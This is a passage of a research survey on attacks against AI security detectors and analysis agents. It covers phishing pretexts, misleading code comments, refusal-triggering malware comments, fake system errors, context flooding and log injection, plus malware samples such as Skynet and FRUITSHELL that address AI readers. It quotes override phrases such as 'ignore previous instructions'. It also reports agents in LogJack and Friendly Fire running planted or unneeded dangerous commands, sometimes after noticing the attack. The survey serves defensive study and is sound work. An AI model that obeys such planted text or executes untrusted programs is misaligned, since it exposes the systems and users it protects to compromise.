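An attacker can also alter a page's logo or code without adding any text aimed at the model. *From ML to LLM* (Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) describes PhishOracle, a tool that turns legitimate pages into phishing pages by making such changes. It can fade, blur, rotate or watermark a logo, add login pop-ups, or pad the code with meaningless elements. The researchers tested older detectors and a system built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, an early and inexpensive model. The system names the brand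 on the page, then checks whether the domain belongs to that brand.

| Detector | What it examines | Recall on ordinary phishing pages | Recall on PhishOracle's pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack model | Address and HTML | 98.32% | 70.86% |
| VisualPhishNet | Screenshot | 88.35% | 72.89% |
| Phishpedia | Screenshot and logo | 81.63% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Screenshot | 97.25% | 79.51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | HTML | 73.83% | 67.55% |

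Gemini with screenshots did best on the altered pages, probably because a general model can recognise a logo despite a watermark or blur. Phishpedia compares the logo with stored examples, so changes to the image affect it directly. The drops only roughly measure the damage from the changes, because the ordinary phishing pages came from a public feed and PhishOracle's pages were altered copies of legitimate sites. Phishpedia's altered set also had only 170 pages.

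Some of Gemini's errors came from a false claim. On one imitation of Yahoo, it named the brand correctly but accepted signup-yahoo.com as Yahoo's own domain, treating the brand name the attacker had put in the address as evidence of ownership. A list of Yahoo's real domains would have helped, whereas a rule against following text in the page would not have, because the attack involved no instruction.

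These changes also have to fool the human visitor. In a study by Kulkarni and colleagues, participants judged about 48% of the generated pages to be legitimate, on average. Changing a logo makes a page somewhat less credible to victims, but a pretext hidden in the code does not.

### False claims in emails and scripts

These attacks succeed much less often in tests outside web pages. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,134 samples, made by adding six kinds of message to 189 phishing emails. Some messages were orders, and others were false claims, such as that the email was part of a legitimate business deal. Only 1.1% of the samples got past GPT-4o, 1.6% past Grok-3 and 2.9% past Claude Sonnet 4.

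The injected messages may even have helped two of the models detect phishing. The 189 emails were phishing messages that GPT-4o had rewritten in polished business language. Without an injected message, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% of them and GPT-4o missed 4.2%. Both missed fewer when a message was injected. All six injected messages named the verdict the attacker wanted, which an ordinary email would have no reason to do. A claim that a site is used for security training does not mention a verdict, which may be partly why pretexts worked so much better in Koide and colleagues' tests.

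The closest test of newer models comes from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that sells security services. Its *Threat report* (April 2026) describes an experiment with 100 malicious or abusive scripts from its own platform, 52 of them for phishing. Cloudflare's team added comments throughout the scripts to assure AI reviewers that the code was legitimate, then asked seven unnamed models for a verdict.

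With 20 comments, the detection rate of one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%. Of the three models that Cloudflare classes as frontier models, one stayed at 67% and the other two improved by three and five percentage points. With 1,000 comments, all three detected more of the scripts than they had without any comments, apparently because they treated so many assurances as a sign of fraud.

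The report highlights a "bypass zone" in which comments made up less than 1% of a file and detection fell to 53.3%, from 67.3% without comments. Much of this drop probably reflects file size. A few comments make up less than 1% of a script only when the script is long, and the models did badly on long scripts even without comments. Adding 20 comments seems to have lowered detection from 17.6% to 12.3% in scripts over 3 megabytes, but raised it from 94.1% to 99.0% in scripts under 100 kilobytes.

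Cloudflare's results suggest that strong models in 2026 are hard to mislead with repeated, conspicuous assurances. They are weaker evidence about a single plausible sentence on a phishing page. A model can check a comment in a script against the code itself, but a pretext on a login page describes its owner's intentions, which the model cannot see.

### False assurances in code review

Research on code review helps explain when false claims mislead models. Many programmers now ask an LLM to check code for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The code usually comes with comments, variable names and a description of the change, and a malicious contributor can put false claims in all of these. Researchers can establish whether the code really contains a flaw, so they can measure precisely how a false claim affects the model's verdict.

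The most reassuring result comes from *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026). Thornton wrote 100 short pieces of vulnerable code and added misleading comments, including claims that a security team had approved the code. The comments changed detection by −5% to +4% across eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none of the changes was statistically significant. More elaborate false claims, which named reviewers or cited real standards, were no more effective on a subset of 30 samples.

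Other tasks and settings give different results. Thornton cites *CodeCrash*, in which misleading comments and names reduced models' performance at reasoning about code by an average of 23.2%. Thornton suggests that vulnerability detection is less affected because the model can recognise known patterns. The flaws in the vulnerability test were also easy to find. Conventional scanning tools could detect all of them, and the commercial models found 89–96% when the code had no comments.

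Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, used harder code and found that models check false alarms more carefully than false assurances. They gave models 916 pairs of real functions, one version vulnerable and the other repaired, with notes that supposedly came from an analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a vulnerable function had the safety check it lacked, and others that a repaired function was missing its new check. The researchers compared each false note with a true note about the same operations to isolate the falsehood's effect on the verdict.

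False assurances lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, and often raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. The models' written answers also contradicted false alarms far more often than false assurances. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with seven new models, though the size of the effect varied.

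This asymmetry favours phishing gangs, who only need to supply assurances. The models in Liu and Gao's experiment often failed to refute false notes, even though they could have done so by reading the function. A phishing detector usually has no comparable evidence to check when a page claims to be an exercise. Asking the models to be sceptical did not solve the problem. The most promising wording, which presented assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy on the first set of functions but not on a new set.

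Context can also change how readily a model raises an alarm without making it better at finding flaws. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code with different information about its author, the task or an earlier scan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 28 percentage points fewer of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code when told that a scan had marked the code safe than when told the opposite, but its false alarms also fell by 32 points. GPT-5.2 found about nine points more when told that the scan had marked the code safe, perhaps because the assurance made it more careful.

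The models in that test were bad at separating vulnerable code from repaired code. When Shahriar and colleagues varied the description of the author, only about half of the models' alarms were correct, which is close to what guessing would achieve, since half of the code in the test set was vulnerable. A hint is more likely to sway a model that is nearly guessing. This helps explain why comments made little difference in Thornton's study, where the flaws were easy to recognise.

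The false claims probably changed the phishing verdicts because they were consistent with the evidence on the page. Uncertainty cannot explain the change, because every model recognised Koide and colleagues' phishing pages without the messages. The claim that a copied Microsoft page is a training exercise gives the model another explanation for the copied logo, the password box and the strange domain. By contrast, a comment that calls a dangerous database query safe conflicts with the query itself, and a capable model can notice the conflict.

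The wording of a claim also matters, and an attacker can improve it. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) first stated in the prompt that the code was free of a particular flaw. GPT-4o-mini's detection of real flaws fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by only 6.9 points. Before the statement was added, GPT-4o-mini had also flagged 96.8% of the repaired files, so it was already poor at telling flawed code from repaired code.

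The researchers then attacked two working code review systems, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, in an isolated copy of the real environment. They tried to reintroduce 33 known vulnerabilities into 20 software projects, with descriptions that presented the changes as safe. Stock false claims failed and sometimes led the reviewer to scrutinize the change more closely. When another LLM revised the descriptions after each rejection, 32 of the 33 changes passed. One successful description included a bogus mathematical proof that the change could not expose private data.

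Thornton's comments, Cloudflare's notices and the 25 messages on the phishing pages were all fixed in advance, so none of these tests measures what an attacker could achieve by revising the text. Alexopoulos and colleagues could revise theirs because they had a private copy of the review system. A phishing gang would need something similar, such as a subscription to the security product or access to the model behind it. The gang could then test a pretext as often as it liked before sending a link to any victim.

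## How an attacker can stop or take over an analysis

Some attackers plant false claims to make a detector return a wrong verdict, while others only want to keep it from returning any verdict. Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software security company JFrog, draws this distinction in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, after examining malware that opens with text addressed to an LLM. The text only has to make the model stop, so it doesn't argue that the file is safe.

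An attacker can prevent a verdict by provoking a refusal, faking system errors, flooding the model with text, or breaking the format of its answer. This helps the attacker only if the detector fails open, meaning it lets content through when there is no verdict, or if the delay itself is useful. If the analyser can also run commands, planted text may cause the model to carry out an action for the attacker.

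### Provoking a refusal

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons, and often add a separate filter that checks the model's inputs and outputs. An attacker can use these guardrails to stop an analysis by putting a forbidden request in the scanned file. The attacker can put the request in a code comment so that the malware still runs.

Attackers used this method in June 2026 in Hades, a wave of the Shai-Hulud campaign, which spreads credential-stealing malware through software packages. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports 37 compromised files across 19 Python packages. Endor Labs examined one malicious script of about 5.4 megabytes. Its first 99 lines are a comment containing a fake classified briefing and requests for instructions for biological and nuclear weapons, and the whole malicious program follows on a single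 line. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis describing the comment as an attempt to disrupt tools that feed the beginning of a file to a language model.

Security companies disagree about what the attackers wanted. StepSecurity describes the opening text as an order to ignore the code below and report the package as clean, and Zscaler agrees. The contents that Endor Labs describes fit better with an attempt to make the model refuse the analysis. An attacker who wanted a clean report would have no reason to add a demand for weapons instructions, which could stop the model from reporting anything.

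Cohen provides the best evidence that the method can work. He gave one Shai-Hulud file of this kind to several models through chatbots, APIs, a coding agent and a local installation. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's guardrail blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the file to the end and reported both the planted text and the hidden program.

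In the blocked cases, Cohen saw the model begin a correct analysis, noting the suspicious code and the planted text, before the guardrail replaced it with a refusal. A more capable model would therefore not have helped. Cohen tested only one file and does not report the number of repetitions, and providers often adjust their guardrails. The results show that the attack can succeed, but not how often it does.

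The same idea appeared in an attack on a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script from UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, that contains a comment asking for help making a nuclear weapon. The script was meant to install MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group usually targets the transport and energy sectors and has passed its access on to Sandworm, a unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

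The security company ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. ESET infers the attackers' aim from the comment and reports no test in which the comment stopped a scanner. Cohen's result makes it plausible that the comment would work, but his file opened with a long imitation of secret weapons documents. UAC-0099 used a short request, which a model could more easily ignore.

An earlier experiment gives some reason for doubt. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) added several kinds of inert text, including weapons terms and legal threats, to a harmless JavaScript program and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse it. The text had no effect in any of the seven tests, and the model identified it each time as dead code or prompt injection. The tests were exploratory, with one run each, and the wording differed from the Hades comment. Together with Cohen's test, they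 suggest that the outcome depends on the exact text and on the filter in use that month.

In Guzmán Lorenzo's experiment, functions that really behaved like malware did trigger refusals, in all three runs on Opus 4.6 and all three on the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the scoring counted any answer containing words such as "malware" or "do not run" as a refusal. Such an answer is a refusal to someone who wants the code rewritten, but from a detector it may be a correct verdict in the wrong format.

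Until May 2026, an attacker could also stop Claude without mentioning weapons. Anthropic had published a test string that always triggered a refusal, so that developers could check how their software handled one. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string also worked when an outsider supplied it. The blogger aphyr found that Claude ended conversations when it read a web page containing the string, but only if the string was in certain parts of the page. Olejnik points out that a copy in a design document or a bug report could end an automated review before any checks ran.

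This is the clearest demonstration of a forced refusal, because the string was designed to trigger one regardless of the model's judgement. Malware authors noticed it too, and the leaked Shai-Hulud code contained such a string. Anthropic has since patched the behaviour.

Models also refuse defenders' requests when no attacker has tried to cause a refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests from a cyber defence competition. A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious.

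### Fabricating system errors

A model can also stop because it accepts a false report that its tools have failed. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, analyses a program that lets its operator control a Mac remotely and steal browser data, command histories and the file that stores the user's passwords. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea.

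The program contains a 3.5-kilobyte block of 38 fabricated "system" messages. They report expired credentials, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated failures, and some warn of security flaws that do not exist. The attackers surrounded the messages with markers like those an automated analysis tool might use to separate its own instructions from the sample. If the model mistakes the messages for reports from the tool, it abandons the analysis, cuts it short or refuses to continue.

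This approach doesn't depend on a guardrail, so it could affect a model that would never refuse to analyse malware. It exploits the weakness that Ye and colleagues measured, in which models infer the source of a passage partly from its style. SentinelLABS examined the program without running it and does not report testing it against an analysis tool. On June 23, a month after someone uploaded the sample to VirusTotal, none of the site's static antivirus engines detected it. The fake messages do not explain this, because those engines match patterns in the file and would not act on a message about a full disk.

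The software that runs the model can check directly whether the disk is full or a credential has expired, so a fake error should work only where the developers let the model decide whether its own session has failed.

### Filling the context window

An attacker can try to fill a model's context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once, with junk so that the malicious code falls outside it or the analysis costs too much to finish. ESET describes an attack on npm in which a package's main file repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. Socket, the security company that reported the package, calls it a test of AI malware scanners that combined this flooding with prompt injection, comments meant to trigger safety filters, and disguised code.

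If the phrase takes roughly five tokens, 50,000 repetitions take about 250,000. That would overflow a context window of 200,000 tokens but fill only a quarter of the million-token window of the Opus 4.6 version that Guzmán Lorenzo used. Either way, if an ordinary file takes 5,000 tokens, the flooded file would cost about as much to read as 50 ordinary ones.

The effect of an overflow depends on the detector's software. If the request fails with an error, the detector returns no verdict. If the software silently cuts the file to fit, the model reads only the repeated phrase and may report that it found nothing malicious. The second outcome is worse for the defender, because this verdict looks the same as a verdict based on the whole file.

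ESET reports that the attackers hoped to exhaust the model, but not that they exhausted any scanner. This version of the attack is crude, because a few lines of ordinary code can detect a phrase that repeats 50,000 times. Length is a more serious problem, because the models in Cloudflare's experiment missed most malicious scripts over 3 megabytes, and the Hades script was larger than that. An attacker could pad a script with varied, ordinary-looking code, which is much harder to filter out than one repeated phrase.

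### Breaking the format of the answer

A detector's software may be unable to use a correct analysis if the model's answer is not in the required format. This happened in Koide and colleagues' test when GPT-5 answered as a police dog.

An attacker can also try to cut the answer short. A model marks the end of its answer with a special token, and the software stops collecting text when that token appears. *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) put such tokens into ten harmless programs as ordinary-looking data, then asked two small coding models to analyse each program three times. In several answers, DeepSeek-Coder stopped where it was about to copy the token. CodeLlama often produced code unrelated to the original, such as a function that adds two numbers when it was given a sorting program.

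The researchers present Acoda as a way for companies to protect their own code from LLMs, but a malware author could use it to protect malware. It combines eight alterations, including false comments, alarming names and the end tokens, and searches for the combination that most disrupts a model. It succeeded up to 70% of the time on seven models, most of them now old. Successes included refusals, misunderstandings and broken output, and the models were asked to explain or restore code, not to detect malware.

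The end tokens work only if the model copies them from the file. The model has no need to copy them when the detector returns a single word, but it may copy them when the detector quotes suspicious lines as evidence. Output validation, in which software checks that an answer has the required form, can detect a garbled answer but can't supply the missing verdict.

### One refusal under three policies

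Suppose a company's mail system sends every attachment to a detector. One attachment is a script with malware below a comment that makes the model refuse to analyze it, so the script gets no verdict. A supplier's harmless spreadsheet also gets no verdict that day, because the provider's service failed briefly. The company could handle the two files in three ways.

| Policy when no verdict arrives | Malicious script | Harmless spreadsheet |
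|---|---|---|
| Fail open | The employee receives it | The employee receives it on time |
| Fail closed, with review only on request | It stays in quarantine | It stays in quarantine until the employee asks for it |
| Send to an analyst at once | The analyst finds the malware | The analyst releases it after a delay |

The model gave the same response to the script in every row, but the attack succeeds only in the first. Cohen and Zscaler both advise defenders never to treat a missing verdict as a pass. Neither names a scanner that does this, and the number of detectors that fail open in this way is unknown.

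The safer policies create work for analysts, and an attacker can add to it. Suppose the company has three analysts who each need five minutes per file. In an eight-hour day they can review 288 files. The attacker sends 1,000 harmless files with the refusal-triggering comment and hides one malicious file among them. If the analysts take the files in random order, they have a 29% chance of reaching the malicious one on the first day. If the attacker sends another 1,000 files every day, the backlog grows by more than 700 a day. ESET warns of a similar tactic, in which attackers cause delays by steering AI agents towards actions that need human review.

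Quarantined files do no harm while they wait, but a backlog can lead people to let malware through. Employees complain about missing attachments, analysts begin to skim, and a manager may release the queue in bulk or set the detector to fail open, so that it lets through files it can't analyze.

This flood would be easy to stop. All 1,001 files come from strangers and contain the same odd comment, so the company could delete them with one rule and lose nothing. The attacker does more damage by denying verdicts to files the company needs. Suppose the company's daily budget is 500 million tokens, enough for 100,000 ordinary files. Two thousand flooded files of 250,000 tokens each would use it up, and every attachment after that would arrive without a verdict. A rule that deleted the attacker's files would not clear this backlog, because it would consist of ordinary mail.

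A detector can also fall back on an earlier result when an analysis fails. Datadog's detector does this when its stronger model fails on an oversized package. The cheaper model has already flagged the package as suspicious, so an attacker should not be able to get it marked as safe by overloading the stronger one.

### Attack text in security logs

Security operations centres also use LLMs to read logs, which are records of events such as web requests and failed logins. An attacker can easily put text into these logs, because anyone who sends a request to a public website chooses the address and browser name it contains, and anyone who tries to log in chooses the username. The defender's software records all of this, so a single request can contain both an intrusion attempt and a message to the LLM that later reads the log.

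Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added attack text to one field of every malicious entry. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious entry benign. Text that posed as a note from the security team (false authority) or imitated the end of the log and a finished verdict (forged structure) worked much better. The table gives the share of malicious entries that the model labeled benign, and the share of summaries that followed the planted text, left out the attack or played it down.

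| Defence | False authority, labels | Forged structure, labels | False authority, summaries | Forged structure, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 17% | 49% | 96% |
| Marked fields and a warning that they are untrusted | 15% | 17% | 44% | 75% |
| Marked fields, warning and keyword filter | 22% | 22% | 35% | 27% |
| Marked fields, warning and a fixed set of answers | 33% | 16% | 24% | 38% |

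Forged structure is the closest of these techniques to the fake messages in macOS.Gaslight, so the 96% suggests that such messages can mislead at least a weak model. However, Gaslight's messages were meant to stop the analysis, while Pandey and Bhujang measured whether the analysis reached the wrong conclusion.

Summaries were more vulnerable than labels because the model had to select what to mention. With no defence, forged structure led the model to leave out the attack, understate it or write that nobody needed to act, but never to state an explicit label of "benign" in a summary. Software that searched the summaries for wrong labels would have missed these errors, and so might an analyst who read the summary instead of the log.

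Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers did not reliably help. Against notes that used false authority, adding the restriction left more than twice as many wrong labels as the marked fields and warning alone. The restriction limits the model's answer but does not stop a false note from affecting how the model weighs the evidence first.

The logs were artificial, and a current model would probably do better than GPT-4o mini. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulator from earlier research. It predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time with no defence, but none succeeded against the real model when it labeled entries. Success rates from one generation of models don't reliably predict success rates for the next.

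### Analysers that can run commands

The model in that experiment could only produce text. Many newer systems are agents, which can open files, query databases and run commands. These abilities improve the analysis, since an agent can follow a lead as a human investigator would, but they also mean that text planted by an attacker can cause the agent to take actions. An attacker who deceives such an agent may gain control of the computer it runs on.

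Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, measured this with agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. Shah planted 32 pieces of attack text in realistic logs and error reports and tried each five times on eight models. Most of the pieces were written to look like routine repair instructions. The agents could request any command, but the test software intercepted the commands instead of running them. The table shows how often the first dangerous command that an agent requested was exactly the planted one. The second column shows the results when the developer's prompt also told the agent to report its findings and not carry out repairs.

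| Model | Agent may make repairs | Agent told only to report |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

One sentence in the prompt nearly eliminated the attack for seven of the eight models. Removing the ability to run commands would protect all eight, including Llama.

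An agent can also recognise an attack and still request a dangerous command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the planted text in 72% of trials and never requested the planted command, but it requested some other dangerous command in 19.4% of them. It requested none in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the attack text probably influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 requested a dangerous command in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of harmless ones, which suggests that it was too ready to make changes with or without an attack. Llama requested one on 44% of harmless logs.

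Shah also ran the text through commercial prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 pieces and Google's caught none, although both flagged the same text when Shah submitted it without the surrounding log. The timestamps and error codes in the log apparently made the instructions look like normal operations. These agents repair faults rather than detect attacks, but an agent in a security operations centre reads the same kinds of logs.

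"Friendly Fire", an attack on agents that look for security flaws, followed in July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf developed it for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In their demonstration, the researchers asked a coding agent to test the security of an open-source software library (AI Now Institute, 2026). They had added a malicious program to their copy of the library, with files that made the program look like a normal part of a security review. The agent examined the program, judged it safe and ran it, which gave the researchers control of the computer.

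The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both agents ran in modes where a second AI system, instead of the user, approves most commands. The researchers designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and used it unchanged on the other models. They report that it succeeded "numerous times" but give no success rate.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 detected that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, but both still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injection, neither found any. There was arguably little to find, because the files contained no instruction that conflicted with the user's request. Running a security check is a reasonable step in a security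 review, and the deception was about what the check would do.

This makes Friendly Fire closer to pretexting than to a crude injection. That may explain why the attack worked even on Opus 4.8, which resisted most attacks in Gray Swan's test. The AI Now researchers also mention a real library whose maintainer had planted an undisguised instruction to delete code. Claude Code detected the instruction and did not follow it.

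The institute advises organisations with safety-critical operations not to let AI agents that can run arbitrary code read untrusted data. It extends the advice to agents whose output informs security decisions, which would rule out most of the detectors that companies now use. The experiment supports only the first part of the advice, because a model that has no tools and only returns a label can misjudge a program but can't run it.

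It is less clear whether isolation makes such agents safe enough. Malware analysts have long run hostile programs in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system. The institute argues that sandboxes have flaws too and cites two in Claude Code's, but its attack did not try to escape from a sandbox. A sandbox without passwords or access to other machines would at least leave an attacker much less to steal.

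Human approval may help less than it seems to. An agent that asks before every command is much less useful, and people who see many requests start to approve them without much thought. In this case even an attentive user could have agreed, because they had just asked the agent to test the library's security, and the agent would have been asking to run a security check on it.

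## What attackers have planted in real malware and email

A headline about malware that fools AI scanners can rest on any of four claims.

1. A file, email or page contains text aimed at an AI.
2. The text changes a model's answer in a test.
3. The text gets an attack past a security product that people rely on.
4. Someone suffers harm because the product missed the attack.

Finding planted text in malware or email shows only that it exists. To show that the text changes a model's answer, researchers have to compare answers with and without it. To show that it got an attack past a security product, they need records from that product. To show that it caused harm, they need a victim whom the product would otherwise have protected, because malware can rob people while carrying planted text that has no effect on any detector.

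Security companies found many examples of text planted in malware and email in 2025 and 2026. Cisco's threat research team, Talos, reports that some of this text changes models' answers. None of the companies discussed below has confirmed that planted text got an attack past a deployed product.

### Skynet and FRUITSHELL

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as a half-finished prototype that its author had named Skynet. The program tries to read private files on the victim's computer, but it prints their contents instead of sending them anywhere. Its author also included a passage telling any AI reading the code to forget its instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it has detected no malware.

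The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the passage. According to Check Point's *AI Evasion*, a shorter post about the same sample, the company's AI analysis system flagged the file as malicious and pointed out the attempted injection. Two models is a small sample, and a weaker model might have followed the passage. But the passage was crude even for 2025, and Check Point Research thought a working attack would need far more skill. Skynet shows little more than that a malware author thought of trying prompt injection.

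Check Point called Skynet the first documented case of its kind, and Dark Reading's *And Now Malware That Tells AI to Ignore It?* (2025) repeated the claim. A script called FRUITSHELL is probably about five months older. Fetterman, who works at Talos, calls it the first malware of this type. The Talos collection begins in January 2025, and the public copy of the script that Fetterman links to has that month in its file name. Check Point's claim can still be right if "documented" means described in public, since Google published its account of FRUITSHELL only in November 2025.

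The FRUITSHELL script gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment addressed to LLMs, claiming that nobody needs to analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers. The script contains no code that does this. The comment is mostly pretexting, with a mild instruction.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists FRUITSHELL as "observed in operations", so attackers have used it against real targets. That makes it a more serious case than Skynet. The tracker describes what the comment was meant to do but doesn't report whether it worked, and the script would give an attacker control of the computer even without the comment.

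Other attackers evidently copied FRUITSHELL's comment. Talos found it, word for word, in nine more scripts from at least four actors in the 15 months after FRUITSHELL first reached VirusTotal. None of the nine was a variant of FRUITSHELL, and one belonged to a much more advanced collection of scripts. The comment describes each script as a prime number generator, regardless of what the script does.

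This copying does not show that the comment works. Pasting two lines into a script takes seconds, so an attacker who thinks the comment might fool one scanner in a thousand has reason enough to include it. Attackers also seldom learn whether the comment affected the scanner's model, so a useless comment can spread as easily as a useful one.

### The 84 samples that Talos collected

The broadest study of planted text in malware, published by Fetterman in October 2026, covers 84 distinct samples from January 2025 to July 2026. Talos sorted the samples into four families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE.

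Talos found samples with its own toolkit, which *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes. The toolkit searches information that others have already gathered about suspicious files, such as their readable text, their behaviour in a sandbox and their antivirus labels. It never downloads or runs the files. It has up to 24 search filters, one of which looks for text explicitly addressed to AI analysis systems. Further rules then check for signs of malicious use and for the fingerprints of known families.

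This method works well for finding examples but can't measure how common they are. The 84 samples may come from fewer than 84 attackers, because one author can produce many versions of a program. The filter is also more likely to catch text that openly addresses an AI. It could easily miss a pretext written as an ordinary developer's note, and Koide and colleagues found that pretexting was the most effective technique on phishing pages.

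The model has to read planted text in some form, but a search filter may not scan the text in that form. This weakens Fetterman's argument that planted text must always be in plaintext and is therefore always detectable. Unit 42 found a web page that stores its message in encoded pieces and assembles it in the browser after a delay, so a scan of the original code would not find the finished sentence. An attacker could try something similar against an analysis agent that decodes what it finds in a program.

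Talos also tested whether the text has any effect, whereas Check Point and Google established only that the techniques exist. The best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, which is a high rate for something that takes the attacker almost no effort.

Cadieux (2026) writes in a Talos newsletter, *Making sure the checks get printed*, that "these prompt-injection techniques" steer the verdict about 35% of the time, but that result is for the best techniques, not all of them. A reader could also conclude that a third of malware that uses prompt injection gets past AI scanners, which Talos did not find.

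Both the newsletter and the summary that opens Fetterman's post give the 35% without the models, the prompts or the number of runs. If the models still called 15% of the same samples harmless with the planted text removed, the text would account for only 20 of the 35 percentage points. The 35% is also an average, so each technique might work about one time in three on every model, or nearly always on a few weak models and never on the rest. In the second case, an attacker who knew which model a product used could succeed much more than 35% of the time.

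Some attackers seem to target particular models. Cadieux mentions "template spraying", a technique designed to trick specific LLMs. The name suggests that attackers put imitations of several models' message formats in the malware, hoping that one will match the model that reads the file.

MANTLEMAZE shows how hard it would be to trace harm to planted text. It contains text meant to deceive AI tools, but it also switches off a computer's security software by exploiting flawed drivers, which are programs with deep access to the operating system. If MANTLEMAZE took over a protected computer, the disabled security software would be a more obvious explanation than the planted text.

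The number of samples collected is also weak evidence of how many people encountered them. McBroom (2026), in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, examined 405 malware samples with some link to AI. Only 12 had appeared on protected endpoints, meaning computers with security software installed, and most of the samples were proofs of concept or tests. McBroom's category is much wider than malware with text aimed at a detector, so the ratio can't be applied directly to Talos's 84 samples, but it is a good reason not to count them as 84 actual attacks.

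### Newsletters and romance novels in phishing emails

Attacks in progress are easier to observe in email, because email security companies see messages on their way to real people. One such company, Sublime Security, has a product that includes an AI agent for investigating suspicious messages. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security described two phishing emails with long passages of hidden text. One was a fake cloud storage notice that contained the small print of a genuine Adidas newsletter in size-zero text. The other posed as a healthcare announcement and contained a scene in the style of a romance novel, in text almost the same colour as the background.

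Bertiger and Wescott call this indirect prompt injection, but it doesn't fit the stricter meaning of the term, which is text that a model treats as an instruction. The Adidas text contains no instruction to the detector, and the scene from the novel contains no claim that the email is legitimate. The attackers apparently wanted to dilute the suspicious parts of the message with enough harmless material to make the whole look harmless.

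The senders may not have had LLMs in mind. Spammers padded messages with innocent words long before LLMs existed, because early statistical filters judged emails largely by their words. Sublime's own agent described the romance text as an attempt "to evade spam filters". These emails are therefore good evidence that phishers hide text from readers, but weaker evidence that they do so to target language models.

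Sublime caught both emails. For the fake storage notice, Bertiger and Wescott list signals unrelated to the hidden text, including the impersonated brand, urgent language, suspicious links and a first-time sender. They think the hidden text could change a verdict if it were rich enough and the other signals were weak enough. Wescott told IT Brew that Sublime had not seen the tactic work but could imagine it working. Sublime had seen a few dozen unique cases of it in the week of that interview.

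Bertiger and Wescott also report that commands such as "ignore previous instructions" make up less than 1%, though they don't specify of what total. Even so, the figure indicates that this heavily publicized attack was rare in the email Sublime inspected.

A month later the company published an example closer to those headlines. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a campaign that used emails about a shared document to steal passwords. A long blank space separated the lure from a paragraph in small grey type below it. The paragraph was made to look like technical data from the recipient's browser, including an entry for the page supposedly open at the time. It then switched to the voice of an AI assistant, which explained how it used this data and said that it ignored any embedded instructions.

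Scholten and Filar think the attackers wanted the model to treat the paragraph as its own context and thoughts, and so miss the phishing lure. That is plausible, since Ye and colleagues found that planted text imitating a model's reasoning worked far better than ordinary commands. But the paragraph contains no request for a verdict, and its last sentence is unfinished. The paragraph could instead be left over from a browser assistant that the attackers used to write the email. Scholten and Filar also suggest other uses, such as a tracking marker for the phishing kit.

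Sublime's agent flagged these emails too, and again it had other reasons, including a link that went through a Google address to a malicious site and an unrelated email thread pasted at the bottom. Sublime's product stopped the attack, but this does not show whether the strange paragraph affected the model. To find out, Sublime would have to run the same email through its agent repeatedly, with and without the paragraph.

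### Web pages that address an AI reviewer

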